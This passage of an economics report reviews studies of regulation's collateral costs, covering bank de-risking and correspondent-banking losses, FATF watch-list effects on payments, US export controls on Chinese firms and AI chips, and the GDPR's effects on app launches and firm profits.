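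In *Broken Relationships*, Borchert, De Haas and colleagues (2023) asked local banks why correspondent banks had stopped serving them. They invited 131 banks in late 2019, and 91 completed the survey, from 28 economies mostly in Eastern Europe, Central Asia and North Africa. The most common explanation, at 37%, was that the business was too small to justify the cost of the additional checks. Another 32% pointed to stricter enforcement of the rules on money laundering and terrorist financing, and only 3% to weaker demand from their own customers. These answers fit the profit calculation well, but they came from the banks that lost the service, which may not know why a correspondent in New York or Frankfurt left.

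The economists measured what happened to exporters in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey between 2011 and 2020. They used difference-in-differences to compare firms in towns where at least one bank branch had lost a correspondent with firms in towns where no branch had yet lost one. They paired each affected firm with a firm of similar size, productivity and exports in the same country and industry. The sample contained 23,751 firms in 706 towns and cities.

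Affected firms were 3.8 percentage points less likely to export in the year of the loss and 35.2 points less likely four years later. After two years their export revenue was 53% lower than that of similar firms elsewhere. They sold more at home, but not enough to make up the difference, and after four years they employed 11.8% fewer people.

These effects are very large for the loss of a banking service, and their exact sizes are doubtful. IPP Media's *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (2024), a reprinted column by two of the economists, gives revised figures that compare firms by whether their own main bank, rather than any bank in town, lost a correspondent. The chance of exporting fell by 5.2 percentage points at first and by 19.8 points after four years. The four-year effect is little more than half the earlier estimate, even though trouble at a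 firm's own bank would presumably matter more than trouble at another bank nearby. The 2023 data on lost correspondents also came from only 23 banks, so a few banks with unusual problems could have influenced the results in many towns.

The direction of the effect is much more certain. Both versions found large losses. In the revised version, the losses were largest among small and young firms and firms whose bank had few correspondents to begin with. These firms find it hardest to switch banks. The economists also compared industries across 17 countries in emerging Europe and found that export growth was 8 percentage points lower, and import growth 24 points lower, in countries that had lost many correspondents than in those that had lost few or none.

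Among surveyed banks that kept their correspondents, the cost of correspondent banking services rose by an average of 35% between 2017 and 2019. A study that counted only closed accounts would miss this part of the burden.

### Payments to countries on the watch list

When FATF puts a country on its gray list or blacklist, banks everywhere conclude that customers from that country need closer checking. In the profit calculation, *p* rises for every customer connected with that country, whatever the customer has done. FATF added more than 50 countries to these lists between 2010 and 2015.

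Collin and colleagues tested the effect with data from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. The data included monthly counts of customer payments between every pair of connected countries from January 2004 to August 2014. FATF announces changes to the list only three times a year, so the month in which a country joins it has little to do with events in its economy that month. Collin and colleagues compared the change in a country's payments after it was listed with the change in other countries' payments, allowing for each country's own trend.

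Listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments from abroad, but the number they sent did not change consistently. This only partly supports the model, since banks have reason to worry about payments in both directions. The economists had also expected payments to fall most from countries with strict regulators, where banks have most to fear, but falls were more likely in payments from countries with weak controls. Perhaps banks under strict regulators were already wary of the listed countries and learned little from the announcement.

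Later evidence on prices fits the model better. *Clean Money, High Costs?* (Stebunovs, 2025) used worldwide data on the cost of sending money abroad. It found that money-laundering risk raises this cost more in advanced economies with strong enforcement than in developing countries with weak enforcement.

The missing 7% to 10% of payments can't be taken as a measure of the loss to legitimate users. Some of those payments may have been criminal, and most could have been small, since SWIFT's figures count payments but not their value. Collin and colleagues found little sign that the listings reduced trade, but Fracassi and colleagues found a fall in trade when they studied FATF's evaluations of countries in general. If the missing payments were mostly money sent home by migrants, even a small total could matter a great deal to the families who depended on it. Poorer countries are the most likely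 to be listed.

### From small American banks to large ones

A customer dropped by one bank may find another. *The Weight of Compliance* (Ağca, Slutzky and Zeume, 2026) examines whether this happened in the United States after enforcement became stricter in late 2012. HSBC's fine that year came to 8.7% of its previous year's profit before tax. First Bank of Delaware, a much smaller bank, lost its charter over its money-laundering controls and had to close. Small banks spend proportionally more on compliance. Using a survey of more than 600 community banks, Ağca and colleagues found that this gap was wider in areas with a lot of drug trafficking.

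The economists compared counties that the US government had designated as drug trafficking centers with other counties, from 2010 to 2016. Banks in the designated counties had 53% of the country's branches but filed 74% of its suspicious activity reports in 2012. After enforcement tightened, small banks cut back in these counties and large banks expanded, while the total number of branches changed as it did elsewhere. Large banks made 14% more loans to small firms under a federal program that encourages lending in poorer areas. Total lending to small firms did not change measurably compared with other counties. The number of small businesses grew, as did employment and wages in firms that serve local customers.

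This is good evidence that stricter enforcement need not deprive a local economy of credit. Total deposits in the American counties rose compared with other counties, and large banks were ready to step in. In Colombia, by contrast, Slutzky and Williams found in *Drug money and bank lending* that banks lent less after losing drug-related deposits.

County totals can hide changes in who gets loans. A small bank often lends to people it knows, while a large one relies on collateral and standard paperwork. If a shopkeeper without collateral loses a loan and a homeowner in the same county gains one, the total stays the same. The data also cover loans, not accounts, so they would not show a money-transfer company that could no longer find a bank.

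When GAO examined the problem in 2018, many banks near the Mexican border cited the fines and tougher enforcement as reasons for scaling back there, according to Ağca and colleagues. Their explanations are useful because lending data cannot show why banks scaled back. But banks that would like lighter regulation have an incentive to blame it, and some of the closures were probably justified in a region with a lot of drug money.

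### Did the rules cause the closures?

Regulators have long replied that banks close accounts for many reasons. In a 2014 statement, FATF listed worries about profit, capital requirements, reputation and the aftermath of the financial crisis, and called it a misconception to treat de-risking purely as a money-laundering issue. De Koker and Casanovas answer that most of these reasons are closely tied to anti-money-laundering rules, because the required checks make some customers unprofitable and a laundering scandal would damage the bank's reputation.

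Both sides can be right about the same account. Without money-laundering rules, the account in the example, which brings in £8,000 a year, would earn the bank £5,600 after running costs. A bank that closes it can truthfully record the reason as "unprofitable", although the rules made it so. An account that brought in £2,000 would lose £400 a year even without the rules, and the bank would record the same reason. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs to know what the bank would have earned from each account without the rules. De Koker and Casanovas note that banks rarely disclose such calculations for individual customers, if they make them at all.

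The BNP Paribas fine, which did much to frighten correspondent banks, was for breaching sanctions rather than for money laundering. The closures that followed it are therefore evidence about financial-crime enforcement as a whole, and repealing the money-laundering rules would not have prevented all of them.

The *Thematic review of the de-risking phenomenon* (2025) by Finland's financial regulator, FIN-FSA, has some of the best recent figures on refusals. It draws on a March 2025 survey of ten banks. In 2024 the banks refused about 11% of account applications from companies and other organizations, mostly for reasons unrelated to the money-laundering rules, so the rules accounted for refusals of less than 5.5% of applications. The rules had a larger effect on existing customers, accounting for about half of account closures. The regulators' reply therefore partly holds in Finland, but the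 banks themselves attribute a large number of closures to the rules. FIN-FSA also concluded that de-risking was affecting organizations.

The banks refused only about 0.8% of applications from private individuals. FIN-FSA thinks this is probably because Finnish law requires banks to offer individuals a basic account. Companies are also more complicated to check, so the law may not fully explain why banks refuse individuals less often than companies. Still, the low refusal rate makes de Koker and Casanovas's suggestion of a legal right to an account look promising. Closures of individuals' accounts rose, but some of the closed accounts were unused.

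Even perfect bank records would leave out people who never apply. If money-transfer companies hear that banks turn them away, fewer will ask for an account, and the refusal rate will fall. Suppose 100 companies apply and a bank refuses 40. The next year, the 30 with the weakest prospects don't apply, and the bank refuses 10 of the remaining 70. The refusal rate has dropped from 40% to 14%, but the same 40 companies have no account.

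### What an access study needs

FIN-FSA found gaps in the banks' records of refusals and closures, and most of the banks did not track how long applications took. It recommended that they count refusals and closures by type of customer and record the reasons, including how many resulted from the money-laundering rules. A fuller study of access, whether to bank accounts or to restricted AI models, would need:

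- the number of applications, including those that applicants abandoned partway
- the number of refusals, closures and restrictions, by type and size of customer
- the reason for each decision, with a separate entry for customers who were unprofitable only because of the checks
- the time each decision took
- the number of appeals, and how many of them succeeded
- whether the customer found the same service elsewhere, and at what price
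- a survey of people and firms that wanted the service but did not apply

Appeal figures are the easiest of these to misread. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 applicants, 50 appeal and 30 win. The bank has reversed 60% of the appealed decisions but only 3% of all its refusals. If the appeals were decided correctly, at least 30 of the refusals were mistakes and at least 20 were not, but nobody knows how many of the other 950 were mistakes. Many honest applicants will have gone to another bank or given up, and some guilty ones will have chosen not to appeal to avoid attracting attention. An independent reviewer could estimate the share of mistaken refusals much better by re-examining 100 refusals picked at random.

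The reviewer could count the mistaken refusals but couldn't tell how many refusals the rules had caused. To find that out, a researcher would need the same records from before and after a rule change, or from banks that the change affected to different degrees.

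## US technology export controls and the firms that obey them

American export controls allow before-and-after comparisons because the US government adds foreign buyers to its restricted lists on different dates. Each addition affects the companies that supply those buyers but not similar companies that don't. Economists have used these dates to estimate how much the controls cost American sellers and how much they hurt the Chinese firms on the lists.

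### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the US export control system. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) explains how BIS decides which sales need a license. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of sensitive goods, such as lasers, sensors, computers and toxins, which exporters may need a license to ship. It also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies, institutes and universities that it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Sellers need a license to supply anyone on the Entity List, sometimes even with ordinary goods that other foreigners can buy without one.

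The Entity List began with four firms in 1997 and had grown to 3,313 by early 2026, about a third of them Chinese, according to *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews most applications to supply the listed Chinese firms with a "presumption of denial", so a listing is close to a ban. A committee of officials from several departments can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

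A seller may also be liable if a customer resells its goods to a listed firm. A 2007 rule on goods with possible military uses required a license whenever the exporter knew, or should have known, that the goods would serve a military purpose in China. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, report that small and medium-sized exporters struggled to trace Chinese companies' ties to the military. Many exporters avoided any deal that carried a legal risk, much as banks drop small customers who would cost too much to check.

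Profit lost on sales to listed firms is an intended cost of export controls. Lawful sales that sellers give up and waits for licenses that BIS eventually grants are side effects. The two are hard to separate in practice because some unlisted companies buy on behalf of listed ones, and the seller often can't tell which ones do.

### What American suppliers lost

*Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), the February 2025 revision of a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, matches the Chinese names on the Entity List and two smaller BIS lists with a database of which companies supply which. Its share-price analysis covers 156 American suppliers and 250 events between 2010 and 2022, each a BIS announcement that it was adding one of the supplier's customers to a list.

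The event study predicted each stock's return from how it had moved with the market and with broad groups of similar stocks between 150 and 50 days before the announcement. The abnormal return, which is the actual return minus the predicted one, was close to zero in the ten days before the announcement, so investors had probably not expected the news. Over the next 20 days it averaged −2.5%, with most of the fall in the first few days.

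The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, which implies that it was worth about $34 billion. The economists multiplied the average loss by 156 suppliers for a total of about $130 billion. This total is rough because some suppliers went through several events, and multiplying by all 250 events would give about $214 billion. The estimate could also be too high, because some of the fall may reflect other news about trade with China. For example, BIS added the telecommunications company Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019, during a tariff war that hurt many of the same suppliers.

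That problem affects the suppliers' accounts less. The economists used difference-in-differences to compare affected suppliers with firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China, and so faced the same tariffs. Affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their staff by 6.6% relative to the other firms. Operating profit fell by 25% of its average level. Profit probably fell more than revenue because a manufacturer must keep paying for its factories when orders drop. Banks made fewer term loans to the affected suppliers, charged them higher interest and lent for shorter periods. Spending on buildings and equipment did not change measurably.

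The main estimates leave out 17 cases in which a customer's first listing was not the one that hurt the supplier's share price most. This removes listings that hardly mattered to the supplier, but it also biases the sample toward cases with visible harm. The economists report similar, though noisier, results when they include those cases.

In the three years after a listing, suppliers gained no measurable number of customers in the United States or allied countries to replace those they lost. This makes sense for specialized products, since a supplier was probably already selling to any other willing buyers. The database counts customers rather than sales, so it would miss an existing customer that doubled its orders. But revenue fell, so any extra orders did not make up for the lost sales.

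Suppliers also cut ties with Chinese companies that BIS had not listed. They ended 50% to 75% more of these relationships and took on 60% to 68% fewer new Chinese customers. The percentages overstate the change, because an affected supplier ended a relationship with an unlisted Chinese customer only about once every two years on average. Even so, this is the study's clearest evidence of collateral harm. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that suppliers feared illegal resale, or that BIS would list the same customers later. Only the first motive would make this over-compliance, since avoiding a customer that may soon be off limits is ordinary business planning, and the data can't separate the two.

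Part of the suppliers' lost profit came from sales that the government meant to stop, though the economists describe all of the losses as "collateral damage". The collateral cost to suppliers is therefore less than $130 billion, if that total is right. Nobody knows how much less, because the study does not divide the fall in revenue or market value between listed and unlisted customers.

### Why lost market value is not social cost

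A company's market value reflects all the profits investors expect it to make. The $130 billion is therefore a one-time sum, not a yearly cost. If investors pay about 20 times a company's yearly profit, a loss of $857 million in value corresponds to about $43 million a year in lost profit.

The loss to society could be much smaller than the loss to shareholders. Suppose a supplier's value falls by $800 million. Investors expect it to lose $500 million of profit from listed buyers and $200 million from lawful buyers it has dropped, and they subtract another $100 million because they fear new controls. Only the $200 million is clearly a collateral cost of the present rule. If a Japanese rival takes over the sales to lawful buyers and earns $150 million from them, the two companies together lose $50 million on those sales. The buyers may also lose if the Japanese product is worse or more expensive.

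How to count sales that move to foreign rivals depends on whose gains and losses the analyst includes. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) models a complete end to chip trade between the United States and China. It was written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that wants the controls kept to a minimum. American firms would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year, while firms in South Korea, the EU, Taiwan, Japan and mainland China would gain about $71 billion between them. Most of the lost sales are a transfer for the world as a whole but a loss for the US government. The $9 billion that goes to Chinese firms is worse for the US government because the controls are supposed to hold those firms back.

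Market value can also lead to double counting. Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found in *Navigating Geopolitical Risk* that mutual funds holding the affected suppliers' shares had lower returns. These lower returns are largely the same loss, so an analyst should not add them to the $130 billion. That total does not include the losses of employees who lose their jobs, which would have to be added.

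*Collateral Damage*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that an index of 30 large chip companies fell 8% after new controls in October 2022 and 3% after an update a year later. The index then recovered, but that does not cancel the cost, because demand for AI chips was growing quickly and the shares might have risen further without the controls. *Collateral Damage* also wrongly attributes the 2.5% fall measured by the New York Fed to the October 2022 announcement alone, when that figure is an average over all 250 events.

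### Research spending at chip companies

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found no sign that the controls reduced research at 30 companies from the same index. Critics of the controls worry that chip companies will do less research if they have less revenue. Andreas Schumacher, who wrote the paper, used managers' statements to investors to sort the companies into affected and unaffected groups, then compared their research spending in the two years before and after each set of controls. Both groups raised spending by about 30% after BIS listed Huawei in 2019. After the October 2022 controls, affected companies raised it by 68% and unaffected companies by 27%.

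The controls almost certainly did not cause the faster growth. They covered the most advanced chips and the machines that make them, so the affected companies were those with the most to gain from the AI boom. Schumacher also gives this explanation, and adds government subsidies, the companies' intact ties to leading customers and suppliers, and their large profits.

The same boom makes it impossible to rule out harm. Without the controls, the affected companies might have raised research spending by 80%. The controls would then have reduced that growth by 12 percentage points, but the comparison would look just as favorable. Schumacher also used the index's membership in September 2024, so the sample would miss any company that had done badly enough to drop out by then.

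These results are compatible with those of Crosignani and colleagues, who found lower profits but steady investment. A profitable company that loses some customers can protect its research budget and let shareholders and staff bear the loss. This may be harder for smaller suppliers, or when demand for chips is weak.

### Waiting for a license

A lawful exporter can lose business while waiting for a license, even if BIS eventually approves it. The law gives BIS 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the president, and only a few circumstances pause the count, such as waiting for the applicant to answer a question. BIS reported an average review time of 38 days for fiscal year 2023. In a survey conducted between January and March 2026 for CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, 56% of the exporters who answered a question about their average review time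 reported more than 180 days, and only 22% reported a time within the 90-day limit.

These percentages come from a survey that three chip and technology trade associations sent to their members, of which only 31 gave substantive answers. Only 27 appear to have answered the question about review times, so 56% would be 15 firms. Even if those 27 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be between about 37% and 72%.

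The respondents were not a random sample, which matters more than their small number. An export manager who has waited a year for a license has a strong reason to fill in a survey about delays. Suppose the associations had reached 300 exporters, and 30 of them, or 10%, had average waits of more than 180 days. If 15 of those 30 replied, but 12 of the other 270 did, 56% of respondents would report waits that long. More replies would not fix this if firms with long waits were still more likely to reply.

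CSIS acknowledges this bias and lists several others. About two-thirds of the respondents were chip firms, and 94% had more than 500 employees. Firms that named China as a main market had a median wait of 210 days, compared with 135 days for the other firms, of which there were only seven. BIS may have good reasons to take longer over sales to China. The 38-day average also covers all kinds of exports, so the survey can't show that the typical wait has grown fivefold.

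The survey is better evidence that long waits exist than of how common they are. Some large exporters with full-time compliance staff were waiting well beyond the legal limit. Several had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials to find out the status of their applications. A small exporter might not be able to afford such help.

The cost of these delays is harder to measure than their length. Among the firms that gave a figure, 76% had more than $10 million of exports held up, but how much a delay costs the seller depends on whether the sale still goes through. If a $10 million sale goes through six months late and the seller pays 8% a year to borrow, the delay costs about $400,000 in interest. If the customer buys from a competitor instead, the seller loses its whole profit on the sale. In the survey, 54% of respondents had lost business because of delays.

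BIS could settle much of this by publishing review times by type of product and destination. CSIS recommends publishing processing times regularly. To measure the collateral burden, BIS would also need to separate approved applications from refused ones, because a long wait before a justified refusal does very little harm to lawful trade.

### What happened to the targets

Controls that cost suppliers billions might still be worthwhile if they weakened the firms they target. Albertson and colleagues at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, used difference-in-differences to compare Chinese firms on the Entity List with unlisted firms in the same industries. Listed firms' revenue fell by 58%, their staff by 33% and their total assets by 36%. The drop in revenue grew from 35% after one year to 82% after five, although the five-year figure comes only from firms listed before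 2020.

Such a large fall in revenue is surprising, since the controls restrict what a firm can buy, not what it can sell. Albertson and colleagues suggest that the firms' products got worse without American parts, that customers saw them as risky, or that the firms could not fill orders. Crosignani and colleagues found that listed Chinese firms replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones and kept about the same number of suppliers overall. Revenue could still have fallen if the Chinese parts were worse.

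Listing had no measurable effect on the firms' solvency, so they seem to have shrunk without going bankrupt. But only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese firms on the list had enough data, including at least three years of accounts after listing, so a firm that collapsed within a year would be missing. On the other hand, the accounts could overstate lost revenue, because a listed firm could move its business to a new company under another name. Albertson and colleagues could not check how often this happened.

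BIS wants to keep certain technologies from China's military. A company that sells fewer phones may still be able to make the chips the military needs, so a drop in sales does not necessarily make it less of a threat. Evidence on research is more useful for judging the threat, and it is less encouraging for supporters of the controls.

Liu and colleagues studied the 2007 rule on goods with possible military uses. An early draft covered 77 categories of products, but BIS dropped 18 after considering their military value, how much the United States exported and whether other countries made them. The economists could therefore compare Chinese firms that had imported the controlled products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. The first group's imports of controlled products from the United States fell by 89.5%, and its imports of those products from all countries fell by 55.4%,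 so other foreign suppliers filled only part of the gap.

The same firms raised their research spending by 49.1% relative to the comparison group. Their patent applications rose by 41.3%, and those related to the controlled technologies by 65.1%. The evidence for patents is stronger, because the increase in patents remained statistically significant when the economists paired each firm with a very similar one, while the increase in research spending did not.

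Chinese companies that made the controlled products themselves also applied for more patents in those fields. Their applications rose 361%, but only from about 0.02 per firm per year to about 0.09. The economists identified these suppliers from tax records for 2014, seven years after the rule. Companies that had invented good substitutes by then were more likely to have become suppliers, which could exaggerate the effect.

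The Chinese firms did more research, but their sales fell by 3.4% relative to the comparison group, and some of the research presumably went into replacing products they would rather have bought. The extra patents are also a bad sign for the US government, because if Chinese firms learn to make a controlled product, the United States loses both the sales and the ability to withhold the product later. The benefit of the controls may therefore be large at first and shrink over time. Liu and colleagues' data end in 2013, and their study leaves open whether the research led to lasting gains in technology or productivity.

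### Sales from other countries

Chinese buyers can also turn to suppliers outside the United States. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) measured this in *Throwing sand in the chips*, written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They compared products covered by four rounds of US controls with trade that the controls did not affect, using monthly exports of 32 products, including chips and chipmaking machines, from January 2017 to August 2024.

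US export controls reduced chip exports to China by 21%. Economists estimate that an export tax of roughly 4% to 7% would have had the same effect. That rate is modest for a policy that bans some of the most valuable chips. American firms could still sell older kinds of chips, which the controls did not cover.

The other countries in the study increased their exports of chip-making machines to China by 66.2%, or about $11.45 billion a year. The EU's exports rose by 139% and Japan's by 65%. Taiwan, whose chip industry has close ties to the American one, was the exception, and its exports of both chips and machines fell.

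The economists found no measurable fall in US exports of these machines, so European and Japanese firms probably did not take the $11.45 billion of business from American ones. More likely, Chinese chip makers bought more machines overall. They may have wanted to stock up before other governments imposed controls, and China was also subsidizing new factories. Crosignani and colleagues give the example of ASML, a Dutch company whose machines print the patterns on chips. Chinese firms bought its machines for years before the Dutch government, under American pressure, restricted some of the sales.

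Broad trade categories may not distinguish machines for making advanced chips from those for making older chips, which are less of a security concern. The increase therefore doesn't show how much restricted technology China obtained, but it suggests that one country's controls work poorly when firms elsewhere sell similar products.

### The rules on AI chips in late 2026

A company that can't buy advanced chips may still be able to rent them from a data center in another country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced a rule in November to close this route. The rule took effect on November 19, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). Sellers now need a license for advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if they know a data center will use them to provide more than a set amount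 of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

Sellers also need a license to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that buyers will pass them on to China. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller meets reporting requirements. A law-abiding Malaysian company may therefore have to wait for chips that an American competitor in the same city can get without a license. The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system. The government had already stopped enforcing that rule.

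Data centers that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a license. More than half of the firms that answered CSIS's question about review times reported average waits at least twice that long. Those firms are not typical, but an operator that expects a similar wait may drop its Chinese customers before BIS has decided. It may also turn away smaller Chinese customers that would not put it over the limit, to avoid tracking who owns each customer and how much computing power they all use together.

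## The GDPR's effect on apps, small firms and investment

The American suppliers in the export-control studies were mostly large listed companies. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also covers very small sellers, such as a student with a running app. The EU passed the law in April 2016 and began enforcing it on May 25, 2018. Economists have since measured its effects on profits, data storage and investment, and one group has tried to estimate how much users lost because developers didn't create some apps.

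### What the law asks of a small developer

The GDPR applies to firms that handle the personal data of people in the EU, wherever the firms are based. Jiménez Hernández, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, points out that the law has no minimum size threshold. Personal data includes an email address or a phone's IP address, so a small app that shows targeted ads is almost certainly covered.

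The developer needs a legal basis for each use of the data. According to *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation*, Johnson's (2022) review of the economic studies, the usual ones are the user's consent, a contract with the user, and the firm's legitimate interest. Consent has to be an active choice, so a pre-ticked box doesn't count, and the developer must name every other company that will receive the data. Users can ask for a copy of their data or tell the developer to correct or delete it. The developer must keep the data secure and report a breach within 72 hours. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is larger.

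Most fines are far smaller, and more than half of the 1,279 published fines that Johnson counted up to September 2022 were €10,000 or less. Some developers were still frightened. For *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had finished an app and decided not to launch it. One developer reported having "removed several small apps completely in order to minimize the risk", much as banks do when they drop small customers. Developers who had left the business by 2019 could not answer, so the survey probably understates the effect.

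Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it doesn't grow with the number of users. Suppose a lawyer, a privacy notice and a tool for deleting user data cost €2,000 in total. That is 0.4% of annual revenue for an app that earns €500,000 a year, but four years' revenue for one that earns €500 a year.

A fixed cost affects new and existing apps differently. Suppose a developer expects a new app to cost €9,000 to build and earn €10,000 over its life. If the GDPR adds €2,000 in compliance costs and reduces ad revenue by 5%, the developer expects to lose €1,500 and doesn't build the app. For an existing app, the developer has already paid the building costs and only has to compare future revenue with the €2,000. The developer would keep an app that would still earn €2,500 but withdraw one that would earn only €1,000.

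The apps that leave have therefore already failed to earn much, but the apps nobody builds are a greater worry because some might have become popular.

### The apps that left Google Play

Janßen and colleagues checked Google's Play Store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019 and recorded 4.1 million apps. The number available rose to 2.8 million at the end of 2017, then fell by about a third during 2018. In the year around the start of GDPR enforcement, 1.4 million apps left the store, about 1.1 million more than usual.

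Few people were using the apps that left. Those apps had a combined market share of about 3.3%, and their developers had rarely updated them. Usage was also low across the whole store. The economists used new user ratings as a proxy for usage, and in more than half of their quarterly observations, the app had received no new ratings.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) argued in a response that Google had removed most of these apps itself. In 2017 Google began acting against apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy, and that December it announced new technical standards. They also pointed out that almost half of the drop came before enforcement began. The number of apps fell by 116,654 on a single day in late March 2018 and by another 500,000 by the end of April. It then held steady for a month before falling by a further 750,000 between May 19 and October.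 Apple had always removed outdated apps from its App Store, which had no similar collapse.

The evidence that Google removed the apps is incomplete. According to press reports cited in the response, the technical standards applied to new and updated apps from late 2018, which wouldn't explain why old apps disappeared that spring. But a drop of more than 100,000 apps in one day looks much more like a decision by the store than like thousands of developers acting separately.

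Janßen and colleagues have some evidence that the GDPR caused apps to leave Google Play. Of the apps that asked for at least one sensitive permission, such as access to location or contacts, 29.7% left within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of the others. The GDPR would produce this pattern, but so would Google purging apps that mishandled data.

Comparing countries doesn't establish the cause of the drop either. In the year after enforcement began, 42.1% of apps by EU developers left the store. In six other countries, including India, Japan and Russia, the figure ranged from 37.7% to 50%. Janßen and colleagues conclude that the GDPR affected developers everywhere, so no country can serve as a comparison group. But a worldwide purge would produce the same figures. It would also explain why the apps disappeared from stores outside the EU, even though developers worried about the GDPR could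 have withdrawn them from Europe alone. The GDPR surely drove out some apps, as the German survey shows, but nobody knows how much of the one-third drop it caused.

The evidence on new apps is better. After adjusting for the time it took to spot a new app, the economists found that launches fell by 47.2%. Launches on Apple's store also fell by about half, from roughly 200,000 a quarter, which a change in Google's policies cannot explain. However, launches had started falling on both stores before May 2018, perhaps because developers were anticipating the law or because the market was filling up. The 47.2% figure compares launches before and after the GDPR with no unaffected group, so it includes the effect of anything else that discouraged developers everywhere. It probably overstates the GDPR's own effect.

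### Putting a value on missing apps

Losing half of all new apps would matter little if developers could predict which ones would fail. Suppose 1,000 apps would have launched and 50 would have become hits, reaching 100,000 installations, which is roughly the usual share. If the law stops 472 apps, developers with perfect foresight would still launch all 50 hits, but about 24 hits would be lost if nobody could predict success.

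The data were much closer to the second outcome. The number of new apps reaching 100,000 installations fell by 40%, which would be 20 of the 50 hits, and the number reaching 10,000 fell by 43.7%. Usage of new apps fell by 45.3% relative to the number of Android users, nearly as much as launches. The usage figure is less secure because it depends on adjusting for growth in the number of Android users. Without that adjustment, usage fell by 32.4%.

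To turn these losses into a loss for users, Janßen and colleagues built a structural model. They wanted to estimate consumer surplus, which is what users gain from apps beyond what they pay. The model assumes that user *i* gets this much benefit from app *j*:

*u*ᵢⱼ = *δ*ⱼ + *ζ*ᵢ + (1 − *σ*)*ε*ᵢⱼ

Here *δ*ⱼ is the app's general appeal, *ζ*ᵢ is the user's liking for apps as a whole, and *ε*ᵢⱼ is the user's personal taste for that app. The number *σ* measures how similar apps are to each other, from 0 (as distinct as the model allows) to 1 (perfect substitutes). At 1, users lose nothing when an app is missing, as long as others remain. Each user picks the most attractive option, which may be no new app.

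The economists then worked through these steps:

1. They inferred each app's appeal from its share of new ratings.
2. They estimated *σ* from how apps' shares changed as the number of apps in the store changed, and got 0.361.
3. They took the store as it stood in the second quarter of 2017 and calculated the total surplus of all users.
4. They deleted 47.2% of the apps at random and calculated the surplus again.
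5. They repeated the deletion 500 times and averaged the results.

Surplus falls by 32%, from $45.0 billion to $30.6 billion a quarter. In this model, surplus is roughly proportional to the number of apps raised to the power 1 − *σ*, so with 52.8% of apps left, a quick estimate gives 0.528^0.639 ≈ 0.67, a fall of about a third. Surplus falls by less than the number of apps because many users switch to similar apps. Average usage of the remaining apps rises from 222 to 292 ratings.

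The 32% is a long-run figure. It describes a store in which every app dates from after the law, and it says little about what users lost in 2018 or 2019. It also changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Fall in consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 32% |
| The law removes a third of apps instead of 47.2% | about 20% |
| Developers can partly predict which apps will succeed | 17.5% |
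| Apps are closer substitutes (*σ* = 0.75) | about 13% |

The 17.5% estimate is the more believable of the two that use the full fall in launches. Janßen and colleagues assumed that developers could predict an app's appeal just well enough to match the observed falls of 40% and 43.7% in successful apps. The correlation between predicted and actual appeal was only 0.12, yet this cut the loss to almost half the main estimate, because the apps with the lowest predicted appeal are now dropped first and even a little foresight saves many of the best ones.

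The model also tends to overvalue variety. It gives each user a separate personal taste for every app, so somebody always likes a new app best, even if it is nearly identical to hundreds of others. A higher *σ* reduces this effect, but the estimate of *σ* relies on changes in the number of apps, which Google may have caused by deleting dead ones. The model assumes that the missing apps would have resembled the apps of 2017, which no data can test.

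Developers may even have been making too many apps before the GDPR. A new app that takes users from an existing one earns revenue for its developer but adds little for users, and it costs money to build. The economists calculate that there were too many launches if the true surplus was less than 28% of their estimate. They can't rule this out, because they have little confidence in the model's dollar values.

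### Profits and sales

The often-quoted result that the GDPR reduced profits by 8% and sales by 2% comes from *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, a 2022 working paper by Chen, Frey and Presidente. Citi, a bank that has to comply with the GDPR itself, funded the paper. The researchers used the accounts of patent-holding companies in 61 countries from 2011 to 2020. For each industry in each country, they calculated the share of output sold to the EU in 2010, then tested whether companies in industries with larger shares did worse from 2018 onward.

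Profits fell most at technology firms with fewer than 500 employees, by about 12% according to Tech Monitor, compared with 4.6% at large technology firms. The 4.6% fall was not statistically significant, so the GDPR may not have hurt the large firms at all. In the full sample, profits fell only about one percentage point more at small firms than at large ones.

There are several reasons to doubt the 8% estimate. The average company in the sample was in an industry that sold only 6.5% of its output to the EU. If that much exposure cuts profits by 8%, the same equation implies that companies in an industry selling half its output to the EU lost about 46% of their profits, which is hard to believe. Chen and colleagues also used gross profits, which are normally calculated before deducting overheads such as lawyers' fees, so much of the spending on compliance shouldn't affect them. Profits in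 the more exposed industries had started falling by 2016, before the GDPR took effect. The economists attribute this to early preparation, but something else may have caused it. The fall in sales was also not statistically significant in several of their checks.

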